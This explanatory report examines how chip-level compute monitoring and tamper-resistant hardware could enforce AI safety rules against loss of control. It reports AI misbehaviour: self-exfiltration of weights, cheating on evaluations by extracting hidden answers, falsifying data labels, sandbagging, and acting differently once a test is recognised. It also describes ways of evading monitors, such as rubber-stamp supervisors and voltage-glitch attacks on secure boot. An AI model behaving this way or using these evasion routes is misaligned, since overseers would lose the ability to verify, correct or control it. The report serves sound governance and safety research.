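# Using compute monitoring to enforce AI safety rules and prevent loss of control

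## What is compute monitoring, and why apply it to loss of control?

Compute monitoring means observing the chips and data centres that run artificial intelligence (AI), either to learn what they are computing or to check what their owners say about it. "Compute" means processing power. Companies train and run the most capable AI models, called frontier models, on very large numbers of specialised chips. Since about 2023, researchers have asked whether those chips could help governments hold AI developers, and one another, to safety rules. Much of the hardware they have in mind does not yet exist in a form that would stop a determined cheat. One danger they hope to reduce is loss of control, in which AI systems act outside human control and people cannot readily regain it.

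### Making and running a frontier model

A model consists mainly of a very large set of numbers, its weights, which determine how it turns an input into an output. Training is the search for good weights. In the first stage, pre-training, a program feeds the model billions or trillions of pieces of text, images or sound, and repeatedly measures the error in the model's predictions and adjusts the weights to reduce it. This takes weeks or months and tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 experts. The chips are graphics processing units (GPUs) or similar designs, and fast links join them into a cluster that works as one machine. Engineers save copies of the weights during training, which an inspector could later use to trace how the training progressed.

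Post-training then refines the model. In reinforcement learning, an important post-training method, the model attempts a task many times, a person or a program scores the attempts, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. A program can often score mathematics and coding tasks, so developers can train models on them at scale without human graders.

Inference means running a trained model to produce outputs. The weights no longer change, but many models give better answers when they use more compute to work through intermediate steps first. An agent is a model combined with software that lets it make plans, use tools such as a web browser, and pursue a goal over many steps with little human help.

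A frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train, but a single copy can then run on only a few (Barnett, 2026, *The Closing Window*). The weights of the largest openly available models come to about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Serving millions of users takes far more hardware. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) cites an older estimate by Amazon's cloud division that inference made up 90 per cent of its workload. So inference may well use most of the world's AI compute, but one dangerous copy could run on so little hardware that nobody would notice.

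Researchers measure training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are basic arithmetic steps such as multiplying two numbers. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, has listed xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Grok 4 came out in 2025, so later runs have probably passed it. Epoch also finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, about the speed of Nvidia's H100, would need some 16,000 years to do as many operations as Grok 4's training run. A hundred thousand such chips at full speed would need 58 days. A rule could limit either total FLOP or FLOP per second, which measures how fast a chip or cluster works.

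### What counts as loss of control

Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as scenarios in which one or more general-purpose AI systems are no longer under anyone's control, and regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". This excludes misuse, such as a criminal having a model write ransomware, because the model does what its user wants. It also excludes malfunctions that people can reverse, such as an agent deleting the wrong folder when there is a backup. Loss of control would look more like an agent that copies its weights to servers its owner does not know about, hides that it has done so, and keeps running after the owner tries to shut it down. Researchers have seen parts of this behavior in the laboratory, including at least one experiment in which a model copied what the researchers had presented as its own weights to a new server when it had the chance.

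Loss of control can overlap with misuse, since someone might deliberately set a system loose out of malice or a belief that AI systems ought to be free. Bengio and colleagues also set aside what they call passive loss of control, in which people rely on AI for so many decisions that they stop steering, even though no system has evaded anyone. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, found that some definitions include failures already occurring in current systems, while others apply only to highly advanced or even superintelligent systems. It proposed a graded scale instead, running from "deviation" through "bounded" to "strict" loss of control. Compute monitoring mostly concerns the severe end, since few people would set up a treaty system to catch failures as minor as a deleted folder.

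Bengio and colleagues name three conditions for the severe loss-of-control scenarios. The system must have capabilities that could undermine human control, such as evading oversight and carrying out long plans. It must tend to use them that way, either because someone directs it to or because training gave it unintended goals. And people must deploy it with enough access and permissions to do harm. Experts disagree widely about how likely this combination is. Some think human extinction is a plausible result, while others think AI will never develop the necessary capabilities or that monitoring will catch problems in time.

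The main argument for using compute monitoring to prevent loss of control is about competition. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* that states and companies racing for economic and military advantage may make their systems as autonomous as possible and cut back human oversight. Each might prefer to be more careful if the others were too. But caution is hard to see from outside, and a state that cannot tell whether its rivals are being careful has little reason to be careful alone. Trustworthy evidence about what rivals' chips are doing would remove some of that pressure. It would not influence a developer who thinks the risk is negligible.

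Chip-level rules may also suit loss of control better than misuse. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, observe that maliciousness is not an intrinsic property of a computation. A search for security holes looks the same whether the person running it means to patch them or exploit them, but the size of a training run, or the amount of compute a company spends on supervising its agents, is a fact about what the chips did. Aarne and Petrie add that states agree more on avoiding loss of control than on most other notions of AI safety, such as bias or misinformation, where views differ sharply even within a country.

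### Why compute is the usual handle

AI developers need compute, data, algorithms and skilled people. Sastry and colleagues argue that compute is the easiest of these to govern, and most later writers start from their reasons.

First, large amounts of compute are detectable. A cluster of 20,000 H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling, and sits in an industrial building that needs permits and a large grid connection. Outsiders can already estimate the capacity of such sites. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, had about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. But finding a data centre does not reveal what runs inside it, and a government could try to hide one underground or inside another industrial facility.

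Compute is also excludable. Whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, if necessary by unplugging a cable, and a chip busy with one job cannot do another at the same time. By contrast, anyone can copy published algorithms and data at almost no cost. Sastry and colleagues give the example of the RSA encryption algorithm, which the United States government tried and failed to restrict in the 1970s. Trained weights are just as easy to copy, which is why so many proposals focus on the stage before the weights exist.

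Compute is also measurable. An inspector can count chips and look up their speed, memory and communication bandwidth, but nobody has a good measure of how much talent a laboratory employs.

The last reason is that the supply chain for frontier AI chips depends on a few companies, as *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes. The Taiwanese firm TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging that frontier AI chips need. Three companies make the high-bandwidth memory, and only the Dutch firm ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. A handful of governments could therefore, in principle, count nearly every new AI chip as it leaves the factory. This concentration also makes the idea contentious, because those governments would hold a great deal of power over everyone else's supply.

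Monitoring compute is a stand-in for inspecting the models themselves, which are what people fear. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* explains that current techniques for reading a model's inner workings are not yet reliable enough to prove anything about the model to another party. How well compute indicates capability changes over time, because better algorithms keep reducing the compute that a given level of capability requires. The estimates that Barnett collects put this reduction anywhere from a factor of 3 to a factor of 60 per year. A model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would therefore take 10²⁵ FLOP in about two years at the slowest rate or about seven months at the fastest, which makes it hard to choose a compute threshold for a treaty.

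### Monitoring, verification and enforcement

People use "compute monitoring" loosely to cover several activities with different hardware requirements. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) sorts 20 proposed mechanisms into monitoring, verification and enforcement. One hypothetical rule can illustrate all three: no training run may exceed 10²⁶ FLOP without a permit.

Monitoring, in the narrow sense, means finding out what compute is being used for. For example, a cloud company might see that a customer has run 20,000 H100-class chips at full power for two months, or roughly 10²⁶ operations, and tell the regulator. Cloud companies already hold most of the necessary records because they use them for billing. However, this information shows only roughly how the chips are being used. Ansari notes that power readings alone cannot distinguish AI training from a climate simulation.

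Verification means giving others good evidence that a party has followed a rule. Here a developer states that its run stayed under the limit, and its chips supply cryptographically signed tallies that add up to less than 10²⁶. The literature calls the developer the "prover" and calls the regulator or rival state the "verifier". If the scheme works as Petrie and colleagues hope, the verifier learns only that the total was below the limit, not the exact figure, the data or the weights.

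Under enforcement, the hardware itself blocks violations. The chips keep a running count and stop when it reaches 10²⁶, unless they hold a valid permit. (Ansari also counts penalties as enforcement, but the narrower meaning is more useful here.) The difference from verification matters when someone cheats openly. Aarne and Petrie point out that verification cannot physically prevent a violation or force anyone to take part, so it depends on the threat of sanctions or of lost access to new chips. A chip that enforces the rule would still block violations after being smuggled beyond the reach of any court. It would also let whoever writes the rules stop computation on other people's computers.

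### How the idea developed

In 2018, Tim Hwang drew attention to compute as a means of influencing AI's social effects. Five years later, *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) set out the first detailed design for checking compliance with training rules, with parts at the chip, in the data centre and along the supply chain. Chips would occasionally log traces of the weights in their memory, developers would keep records that explain those traces, and governments would track chips so that nobody could build up a secret stock. Shavit modelled the design on the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons. The same kinds of centrifuge can enrich uranium for a power station or for a bomb, and inspectors learned to tell the two uses apart. Similarly, harmful and beneficial models train on identical hardware, and their training differs at most in code and data.

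Shavit acknowledged that the framework would not cover small training runs or consumer graphics cards. It also could not deal with a model already trained in secret, because the weights could then spread undetectably. Shavit worried about misuse and about rivals cutting corners on testing, but the paper had no separate section on loss of control.

*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, had a more immediate motive, which was to enforce American export controls that smugglers were already evading. Its central proposal was a security module on each data-centre chip that would check for up-to-date software and, where required, an operating licence. The licence would be a signed permission that expires, and the chip would stop working without it. Much of the technology was already in daily use, and Apple relies on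 something similar to keep unauthorised applications off the iPhone. But commercial versions do not generally protect against a well-funded attacker with physical access to the chip, and CNAS estimated that leading firms would need between 18 months and four years to harden them. The report listed international agreements on training as a later application.

In April 2025, a three-part series on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEGs), commissioned by the British research funder ARIA, made the link to loss of control explicit. A flexHEG is a proposed tamper-protected device that would check or enforce updatable rules on an AI chip. Petrie and colleagues devote a section of the first part to loss of control, and in the third part Aarne and Petrie argue that safety norms could address it. The idea has since become a mainstream research goal in AI safety. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus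 on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes hardware that can attest to who is running what, where and how much. The engineering is less advanced. Ansari rates the mechanisms that a treaty would need most, such as on-chip metering, as the least mature of the 20.

### What has to hold

The case for using compute monitoring against loss of control depends on several steps, and it fails if any one of them fails. The first step is to write a rule precise enough for a chip to check, but Aarne and Petrie concede that even notions of safety focused on loss of control remain "somewhat nebulous".

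The checks must also be hard to cheat, for both careless companies and states with their own chip engineers. Experts disagree widely on how feasible this is. Estimates given to the UN Scientific Advisory Board for hardware that rival states could rely on ranged from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossible.

Monitoring only the best-known AI laboratories would not cover enough chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half.

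Finally, obeying the rule must make loss of control less likely. That depends partly on facts about AI, so better chips alone cannot ensure it. Even if every data centre complied with a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, someone could train a dangerous model with 10²⁵, or run a model from before the limit as an agent on a few GPUs in an office.

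## Which safety rules could be checked by a machine?

A chip can check a rule only if the rule is written in terms of things the chip can measure. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) consider rules about models, their inputs and outputs, and code. Many safety goals can be written as rules of this kind. For example, an order to stop developing a dangerous model becomes a ban on producing any better-performing model derived from it. But a chip can confirm only that a developer followed the technical rule. Baker and colleagues warn that deciding whether the rule achieves its purpose takes a separate analysis, which they do not attempt.

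Most of the candidate rules come from two lists. Aarne and Petrie suggest several aimed specifically at loss of control. The other list is in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working draft by Naci Cankaya of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI. The draft gives examples of rules that the United States, China and others might agree on, and Cankaya published it partly so that experts would point out its mistakes. Caps on training compute are older than either list and are the easiest rules to state.

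### Caps on training compute

A developer complies with this rule if training one model takes fewer operations than the limit. The rule is meant to prevent anyone from training a model more capable than people know how to control. It lacks an agreed way to count operations and a stable link between that count and what the model can do.

For pre-training, the count takes one line of arithmetic. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) gives the standard approximation:

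training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of active parameters, meaning the weights the model uses for each token, and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) it processes in training. The 6 has two parts. Running a token through the model takes about 2 operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the weights takes about 4 more. A model with 10¹² active parameters, trained on 1.5 × 10¹³ tokens, therefore needs

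6 × 10¹² × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

Under a cap of 10²⁶ this model passes, with 10²⁵ FLOP to spare. (Such a cap would be strict by current standards, since Grok 4 took about five times as much.)

Reinforcement learning can use up the remainder quickly. *Neural Thickets* (2026) counts 8 operations per parameter per token for one common method, GRPO: 2 for running the model, 2 for running a reference copy that it is compared with, and 4 for updating the model. Another method, PPO, also trains a second network to judge how well an attempt is going, which brings the figure to 14. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* counts writing each attempt separately from training on it, so its figure for GRPO is 10. Depending on the method and how the operations are counted, the developer in the example reaches the cap after 0.7 to 1.25 trillion tokens of reinforcement learning,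 less than a tenth of the pre-training text.

At least one company has gone far beyond that proportion. Cursor, which makes coding tools, reports in *Introducing Composer 1.5* that post-training the model took more compute than pre-training its base model. If the developer in the example did the same, the total would exceed 1.8 × 10²⁶, nearly twice the cap, and a rule that counted only pre-training would leave out more than half of it.

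A rule that counts all the compute used to train a model has to define what that includes. Developers discard many of a model's attempts during reinforcement learning. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) points out that if a model needs R tries to produce one correct answer, sampling takes R times as much compute, even if the developer trains on only the correct one. Scoring the attempts also takes compute. Guidelines under the European Union's AI Act offer a method that avoids some of these questions by calculating compute from hardware use. It multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed, and the fraction of that speed they achieved. *Thomson* (2026), a developer's account of its own models, applies this formula and includes 32 chips that only ran another model to score answers.

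The hardware method is least reliable in its last factor, utilisation. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* assumes 15 to 35 per cent for pre-training but only 5 to 20 per cent for reinforcement learning. An inspector who knew the chip-hours but assumed 30 per cent utilisation, when the chips had achieved 10, would overstate the compute used threefold and might accuse an honest developer of a violation. If most research compute goes on experiments and other work outside the final run, as the paper finds, a compute cap on each finished model would not limit most of a laboratory's research.

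A cap on training compute might not limit capabilities as intended, even if the compute were counted perfectly. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, relays four ways to get frontier capabilities from a training run below a threshold: fine-tuning a smaller existing model, reusing components of other models, expanding an existing model, and using more compute for inference. The last needs no additional training. Ansari suggests that a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10²⁴ in a model that can try many times and reason at length. Ansari still thinks thresholds are useful as a first screen to identify models that deserve closer attention. Cankaya is more skeptical and expects compute totals to provide little information about whether a state was secretly breaking the other rules on the MIRI list.

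### A quota for supervision

A second AI system can supervise an agent by reading what it does and raising an alarm if something looks wrong. This takes compute and slows the agent down, so competitors may be tempted to do too little of it. Aarne and Petrie propose requiring everyone to use a minimum amount of compute to supervise each deployed model, but letting them choose how to supervise it. A chip would measure how much of the work went to the supervising program, and the operator would pass if that amount met the minimum. Aarne and Petrie don't specify what the minimum should be.

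Suppose a company with 10,000 chips must use at least 5 per cent of them for supervision. It could then use 500 chips for supervision and run agents on the other 9,500. A model uses about as many operations to read a token as to write one, so a supervisor as large as the agent could read roughly one in every 19 tokens that the agents write. To read everything, the supervisor would have to be about a nineteenth of the agent's size, and it would probably be much worse at detecting subtle deception. In practice the company would do somewhat better, because chips process existing text more efficiently than they generate new text, but it would still have to choose between a capable supervisor that reads a small sample and a weaker one that reads everything.

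An honest company would be in that position, but a careless or dishonest one could use a supervisor that approves everything, show it only harmless transcripts, or count ordinary product testing as supervision. It could also send the alarms to an inbox that nobody reads. In all these cases, the company would still keep 500 chips busy and meet its quota. If the supervisor is a copy of the agent, it may also have the same blind spots or unintended goals.

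Rule-makers could add conditions, such as requiring the supervisor to catch examples of misbehaviour that inspectors have planted among the transcripts. But that turns the quota into a test of quality, which is much harder to automate than a count of chip-hours. The best argument for a quota without such conditions is that it removes most of the savings from supervising poorly, because a company that has to set aside the 500 chips anyway has little reason not to use them properly.

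### Records, approvals and bans

Cankaya's draft would have developers report their systems during and after training, and commit every checkpoint, or saved copy of the weights, to at least one independent body. To commit a checkpoint, the developer computes its hash, a short string of characters that changes if anything in the file changes, and gives the body the signed hash while keeping the file secret. Developers would also commit the training data used between checkpoints and scaffolds, the software that turns a model into an agent. To check a file, an inspector or a device computes its hash again, and the developer passes if it matches the committed one.

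This rule addresses developers who show inspectors one model and run another, or who rewrite training records after something has gone wrong. *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification* (Ammann and Dalrymple, 2025) notes that an outsider often cannot be confident that an evaluation result came from the model in question, or that the developer made no changes after the model passed. Commitments would fix much of that, and they probably need less new science than any other rule discussed here. But they do not show whether a model is safe, and they do not cover models that the developer never declared.

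The next step on the MIRI list is to require approval. Developers could run a system, even internally, only after it had joined an agreed list of approved systems. A device would compare the hash of whatever is running with the hashes on that list. Covering internal use makes the rule considerably more intrusive, and opinions differ on whether it is necessary. Aarne and Petrie think states may be satisfied with checking publicly available models, because a company is unlikely to invest huge sums in a model it cannot sell. That seems optimistic for preventing loss of control, because a company can profit from an unreleased model by having it write code and run experiments for the next one, and a model doing this work has many opportunities to interfere with its successors. Either way, the list's usefulness depends on the test for joining it. Cankaya suggests a standard set of evaluations,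 updated as methods improve.

The list also includes banned uses, such as covert influence campaigns, fraud, and helping unapproved users with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. To check these, a machine would have to read a model's inputs and outputs and determine their purpose. Cankaya considers secretly using an approved model for a banned purpose the hardest violation to detect, and reasons that a system able to catch it could also catch unapproved models and secret training. The draft therefore calls for evidence that identifies every pass through a model. Aarne and Petrie doubt that a chip could recognise malicious purposes in general, but think a simple detector might block certain kinds of risky biological data. These bans mostly concern misuse, so an agent that escaped its owner's control while doing legitimate accounting work would not violate them unless it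 went on to do something banned.

### Readable reasoning and other design rules

Many models write out intermediate steps, called the chain of thought, before answering. A supervisor who reads them may notice a bad plan before the model carries it out. Cankaya's draft would require developers to keep the chain of thought monitorable, meaning that the model cannot do its tasks without the text, the text accurately reflects the model's goals and actions, and human supervisors can follow it almost as it appears. The same would apply to messages between agents. Developers would also have to avoid building frontier systems that reason in "neuralese", internal numbers that people cannot read, or at least keep such systems away from high-stakes decisions and tools that act on the world.

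An inspector with access to the design and training code could check parts of this. They could examine the design to see whether the model passes anything other than text from one step to the next, and the training code to see whether the developer had penalised the model for what it wrote in its chain of thought. METR (2026), which tests frontier models independently, praises OpenAI for avoiding such penalties because they pressure a model to conceal its intentions.

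The hard part is checking that a model's written reasoning is accurate. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) reports that, in experiments on 15 models, the faithfulness of this reasoning depended on whether a hint about the preferred answer came from the user or from a tool, and on how openly the hint was worded. So a model could pass a faithfulness test in one setting and fail it in another. Some models also seem to write for an audience. When testers from Apollo Research asked Google's Gemini 4 Argon whether it was in an evaluation, its chain of thought included a greeting to the "evaluators" reading it. The model may well have been reasoning honestly, but a supervisor would prefer text that the model did not write with the supervisor in mind.

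Aarne and Petrie hope researchers will discover other design choices that make models less deceptive or less autonomous, and that chips could then enforce them. Ammann and Dalrymple similarly want hardware to attest that a developer applied safety fine-tuning or left certain data out of training. A model would pass if its measured architecture, code and training data matched the required specification. There is little to put in that specification so far, because no design is known to prevent loss of control.

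Some violations may also involve too little computing to detect. Baker and colleagues limit their methods to work that occupies thousands of advanced chips for months. At that scale, inspectors could check a rule that covers 90 per cent of a model's training data, but not necessarily one that covers all of it, because a small amount of computing would be enough to break the stricter rule. Removing a model's safety training may take similarly little computing. Ansari finds that fine-tuning can defeat safeguards inside a model, although controls outside it, such as those of the company hosting it, can survive.

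### Tests of behaviour and capability

The remaining rules on Aarne and Petrie's list address loss of control most directly. One would require a model to pass an evaluation for deception and manipulation. The danger is that a model could hide what it is doing from its supervisors, which would undermine most of the other safeguards too. Testers might put the model in situations where lying would help it reach a goal, count how often it lies, and pass it if the rate is below an agreed limit. Aarne and Petrie mention that research into models' inner workings might eventually produce an automatic lie detector.

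Another rule would require proof that a model lacks particular dangerous capabilities. One example is autonomous replication and adaptation, roughly the ability to spread to new machines and keep going when people or circumstances get in the way. A model would pass if it failed at tasks that test for the capability. This rule is appealing because nobody needs to know the model's goals to apply it. A model that cannot replicate does not pose that particular danger, whatever its goals are. A more drastic version would be to avoid independent, general-purpose agents altogether and build AI only to help people know and understand things.

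The measurements are much less reliable than the word "proof" suggests. In June 2026 METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the length of task (measured by how long it takes a person) that the model completes half the time. The model often cheated, for instance by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate was about 11 hours when METR counted cheating as failure and over 270 hours when it counted cheating as success, which is well beyond the range where METR trusts its tasks. Leaving those attempts out gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. If a rule required a special permit above 100 hours, whether the model needed one would have depended on how METR scored the cheating. METR did not consider any of the figures robust, and relied partly on other benchmarks and the general trend to judge that the model was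 not far ahead of its rivals.

A single numerical threshold may also be the wrong goal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that even if experts agreed on thresholds, capabilities may interact in poorly understood ways, making it hard to tell when a model has crossed one.

Aarne and Petrie say that a fully private version of these rules would need completely automatic evaluations that can withstand cheating. If no outsider may see the model or its answers, a program on the device must run and mark the test. The developer might cheat by training the model on the test questions. The model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, or behave well only while it believes it is being watched. Cryptography can prove that a particular model scored 98 per cent on a particular test, but it does not help against cheating by the developer or the model, or show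 how the model will behave afterwards.

### When the model recognises the test

Models have become good at telling tests from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use, and asked which were which. It scored the answers by AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgement gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model did best in each of the three commercial families.

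Li and colleagues measured what models can notice when asked directly. They regard the result as an upper bound on what models notice unprompted, assuming the models answered honestly, which nobody has tested. Models also bring up the possibility of a test themselves. Apollo Research's *A Science of Scheming* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra falsified data labels in 0.17 per cent of runs, against 36 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra mentioned that it might be in a test in 41 to 51 per cent of samples, and Apollo had only three days for the work. Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way.

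Evidence suggests that models sometimes behave differently when they recognise a test. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) summarises studies in which models that spontaneously mentioned being tested refused more requests and got inflated safety scores. That is only a correlation, but in other experiments, altering the models' internal representation of being tested changed how often they complied with harmful requests. It remains unclear how large the effect is for the behaviours that matter most here, such as evading shutdown.

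An approval rule could make the problem worse. *Evaluation Awareness*, an overview from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, notes that a model may present itself as more trustworthy than it is if it infers that it must appear safe to be released. Under a treaty with an approved list, that inference would be correct, and the rule would be public.

One response is to look inside the model. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that a simple statistical probe of internal activity could separate test prompts from real ones in all six models it examined, so evaluators might be able to tell when a model suspects a test but does not say so. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026) argues that evaluators need more access to models' internals because tests that look only at outputs are becoming less informative about deception.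 But developers and states want to withhold that access from inspectors. A device on the chip could perhaps run the probe without showing anyone the weights, but the probe would still have to work automatically and withstand cheating, the same requirement as before.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists among its priorities tests that models cannot distinguish from real settings. Until such tests exist, a clean result is weak evidence that a model is safe. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviewed studies of the properties that could lead to loss of control and, on that evidence, rated loss-of-control scenarios only weakly plausible. It attributed the rating to immature evaluation science and warned against reading it as a finding of low risk.

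### What partial checks can still do

Evaluations could still be useful in a treaty, but these problems count heavily against relying on a chip alone to determine whether a model is safe. Aarne and Petrie suggest partly manual tests, in which inspectors interact with a model and observe its behavior without learning its technical details. The hardware would be used for the easier task of proving that the model being inspected is the one the developer trained and will deploy. This would take far fewer special chips than monitoring a whole training run. Human testers can also change their approach when something looks odd, but they need enough time and independence. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol before publication, although METR says that this did not alter its conclusions.

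Narrower rules can also require developers to report test results without requiring a judgment on whether the model is safe. Devices could confirm that a developer ran a named evaluation at agreed points in training and reported the true score, and rivals could then draw their own conclusions. Aarne and Petrie see a related use after an incident. If a state announced that one of its models had made a sophisticated attempt to game its training, other states might suspect a trick to slow them down. Verifiable records would make the warning more credible, which could do more to prevent loss of control than another passed test.

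A sensible rule would also treat good and bad results differently. A model that copies itself to another server during a test has shown that it can, and a rule could reasonably stop its deployment on that basis. A model that doesn't copy itself may lack the ability or the tendency to do so, or it may have detected the test. METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly, because this suggested that OpenAI's monitoring would also catch worse tendencies. METR says it could become more worried if future models misbehave much less, because they may have learned to avoid detection. An automatic rule that rewards low rates of misbehaviour would approve those models.

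## How could a chip watch and block its own work?

To hold a developer to a compute cap or a list of approved models, a chip has to measure its own work in a way its owner cannot falsify, and it may also have to stop running. Today's AI chips already have some of the parts for this, which manufacturers included mostly to protect customers' data in shared data centres. The proposals differ mainly in how much they would add to these parts.

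### What AI chips already have

Every AI chip runs firmware, the low-level code that controls the device. With secure boot, the chip checks a cryptographic signature on the firmware each time it starts and runs the code only if the manufacturer signed it. The manufacturer signs with a private key, and the chip holds the matching public key, which can check signatures but not make them. Rollback protection also checks the firmware's version, so that an owner cannot go back to old firmware with a known security hole.

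Nvidia's H100 also has its own secret keys, fused into the chip at the factory. The chip uses them to sign statements about the firmware and settings it is running, which is called attestation. Confidential computing combines these features with encryption, so even the company operating the machine cannot read a customer's work. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) found that Nvidia's version did not yet work across several servers, as a frontier training run would require, though Nvidia planned to extend it.

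The H100 also has performance counters that record operations, memory accesses, network traffic and power use. Ansari considers them the cheapest starting point for metering but also the easiest to cheat, because engineers designed them for debugging and left them accessible through the firmware.

An owner with the right equipment may be able to defeat secure boot. In a voltage-glitch attack, the attacker loads altered firmware and disturbs the chip's power supply at the exact moment of the signature check, so that the check wrongly passes. Designers can make the chip repeat the check to catch inconsistencies, but Nvidia does not claim that its confidential computing withstands sophisticated physical tampering. The existing features may be good enough for a regulator dealing with companies it can inspect, but probably not for rival states.

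### Putting a guarantee processor on the data path

A flexHEG adds a guarantee processor, which applies the rules, and a secure enclosure around both that processor and the AI chip. In the most robust design that Petrie and Aarne describe, the guarantee processor is an "interlock", meaning that all data and instructions going into or out of the AI chip pass through it or through a buffer it can read. The verifier then has less need to trust the AI chip's internals, which the manufacturer keeps secret. The guarantee processor can be much smaller and simpler than the AI chip, and its designers could publish everything about it for others to audit.

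From this position it can read the instructions sent to the AI chip and the traffic between chips. It may also be able to read the chip's memory directly, along with its counters and power use. Someone trying to cheat might falsify any one of these signals, but keeping them all consistent would be harder.

The guarantee processor could also redo a random sample of the arithmetic. Nvidia's Blackwell chip has 192 main computing units, and Petrie and Aarne would like a guarantee processor fast enough to duplicate one unit's work. It could recheck about one result in 192. If a developer falsified 1,000 results, the chance that all escaped the check would be (191/192)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.5 per cent.

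An interlock closer to the AI chip can read more, but it also has to keep up with more data. An H100 exchanges about 3,000 gigabytes a second with its memory, 900 with neighbouring chips over Nvidia's NVLink connections, and 128 over the route to the wider network. Encrypting and authenticating a byte takes roughly 75 operations, so protecting the NVLink traffic would take

900 × 10⁹ × 75 ≈ 6.8 × 10¹³ operations a second,

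or about 3 per cent of what the chip can do. The same sum gives 11 per cent for the memory traffic and 0.5 per cent for the network route. Dedicated encryption circuits might bring these figures down.

Petrie and Aarne roughly guess that AI companies would ordinarily tolerate a cost increase of 1 to 2 per cent, rising to 5 per cent if regulations required it and 20 per cent with high-level backing. Encryption alone could therefore use up most of the tolerable increase unless the interlock sits on the slower network route. Ansari makes the broader complaint that nobody has published an analysis of how much performance a chip would lose if all its traffic passed through another processor.

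One cheaper option is to authenticate only a random sample of the traffic, but this leaves the data readable, and an attacker who alters a few packets might go undetected. Another is to build the interlock into the network card, which data-centre operators can already replace. In Nvidia's NVL72 rack, however, 72 chips exchange data over NVLink without going through the network cards. An interlock in the network card therefore couldn't observe much of what happens inside the rack, unless it relied on memory readings that are easier to fake.

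### Counting operations across a cluster

In a large training run, thousands of chips pass intermediate results back and forth, which makes it easy to count the same work twice. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B. Chip B performs 1,000 more and returns its result labeled with the total, 3,000. If A adds this to its own 2,000, it gets 5,000, although the two chips have performed only 3,000 operations.

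Petrie and Aarne solve this by keeping a separate entry for every chip. Each guarantee processor attaches its whole log to the data it sends. When processor i receives a log from processor k, it updates its entry for each chip j to the higher of the two values:

Lᵢ(j) ← max(Lᵢ(j), Lₖ(j))

The total compute behind any result is the sum of the entries in its log. In the example, B returns a log with 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B. A already has the first entry, so it adds only the second and gets the correct total of 3,000. Each entry takes about 28 bytes, so a log for a million chips would be about 28 megabytes, which is small compared with the gigabytes that chips in a cluster already exchange.

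The method assumes that each guarantee processor has an accurate count of its own chip's operations, whether from performance counters, instructions or power use. It also assumes that the training run starts from scratch. Operators would have to switch the chips off and on again to clear their memory, but a developer could still bring in a partly trained model disguised as training data, and the count would miss the operations already used to train it.

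To prevent this, an auditor could inspect the incoming data and sign its hash. Alternatively, the device could accept only data whose hash had been on record for, say, three months. Under a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP, a developer trying to reach 10²⁷ would then need ten runs with nine waits between them, which would take at least 27 months. (Petrie and Aarne round this up to ten restarts and 30 months.) A delay of a few seconds might be enough against a developer who splits one run across several clusters at once, because the parts of a training run need to exchange results constantly.

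The count may also miss work that never contributes to a message, such as the attempts that developers discard during reinforcement learning.

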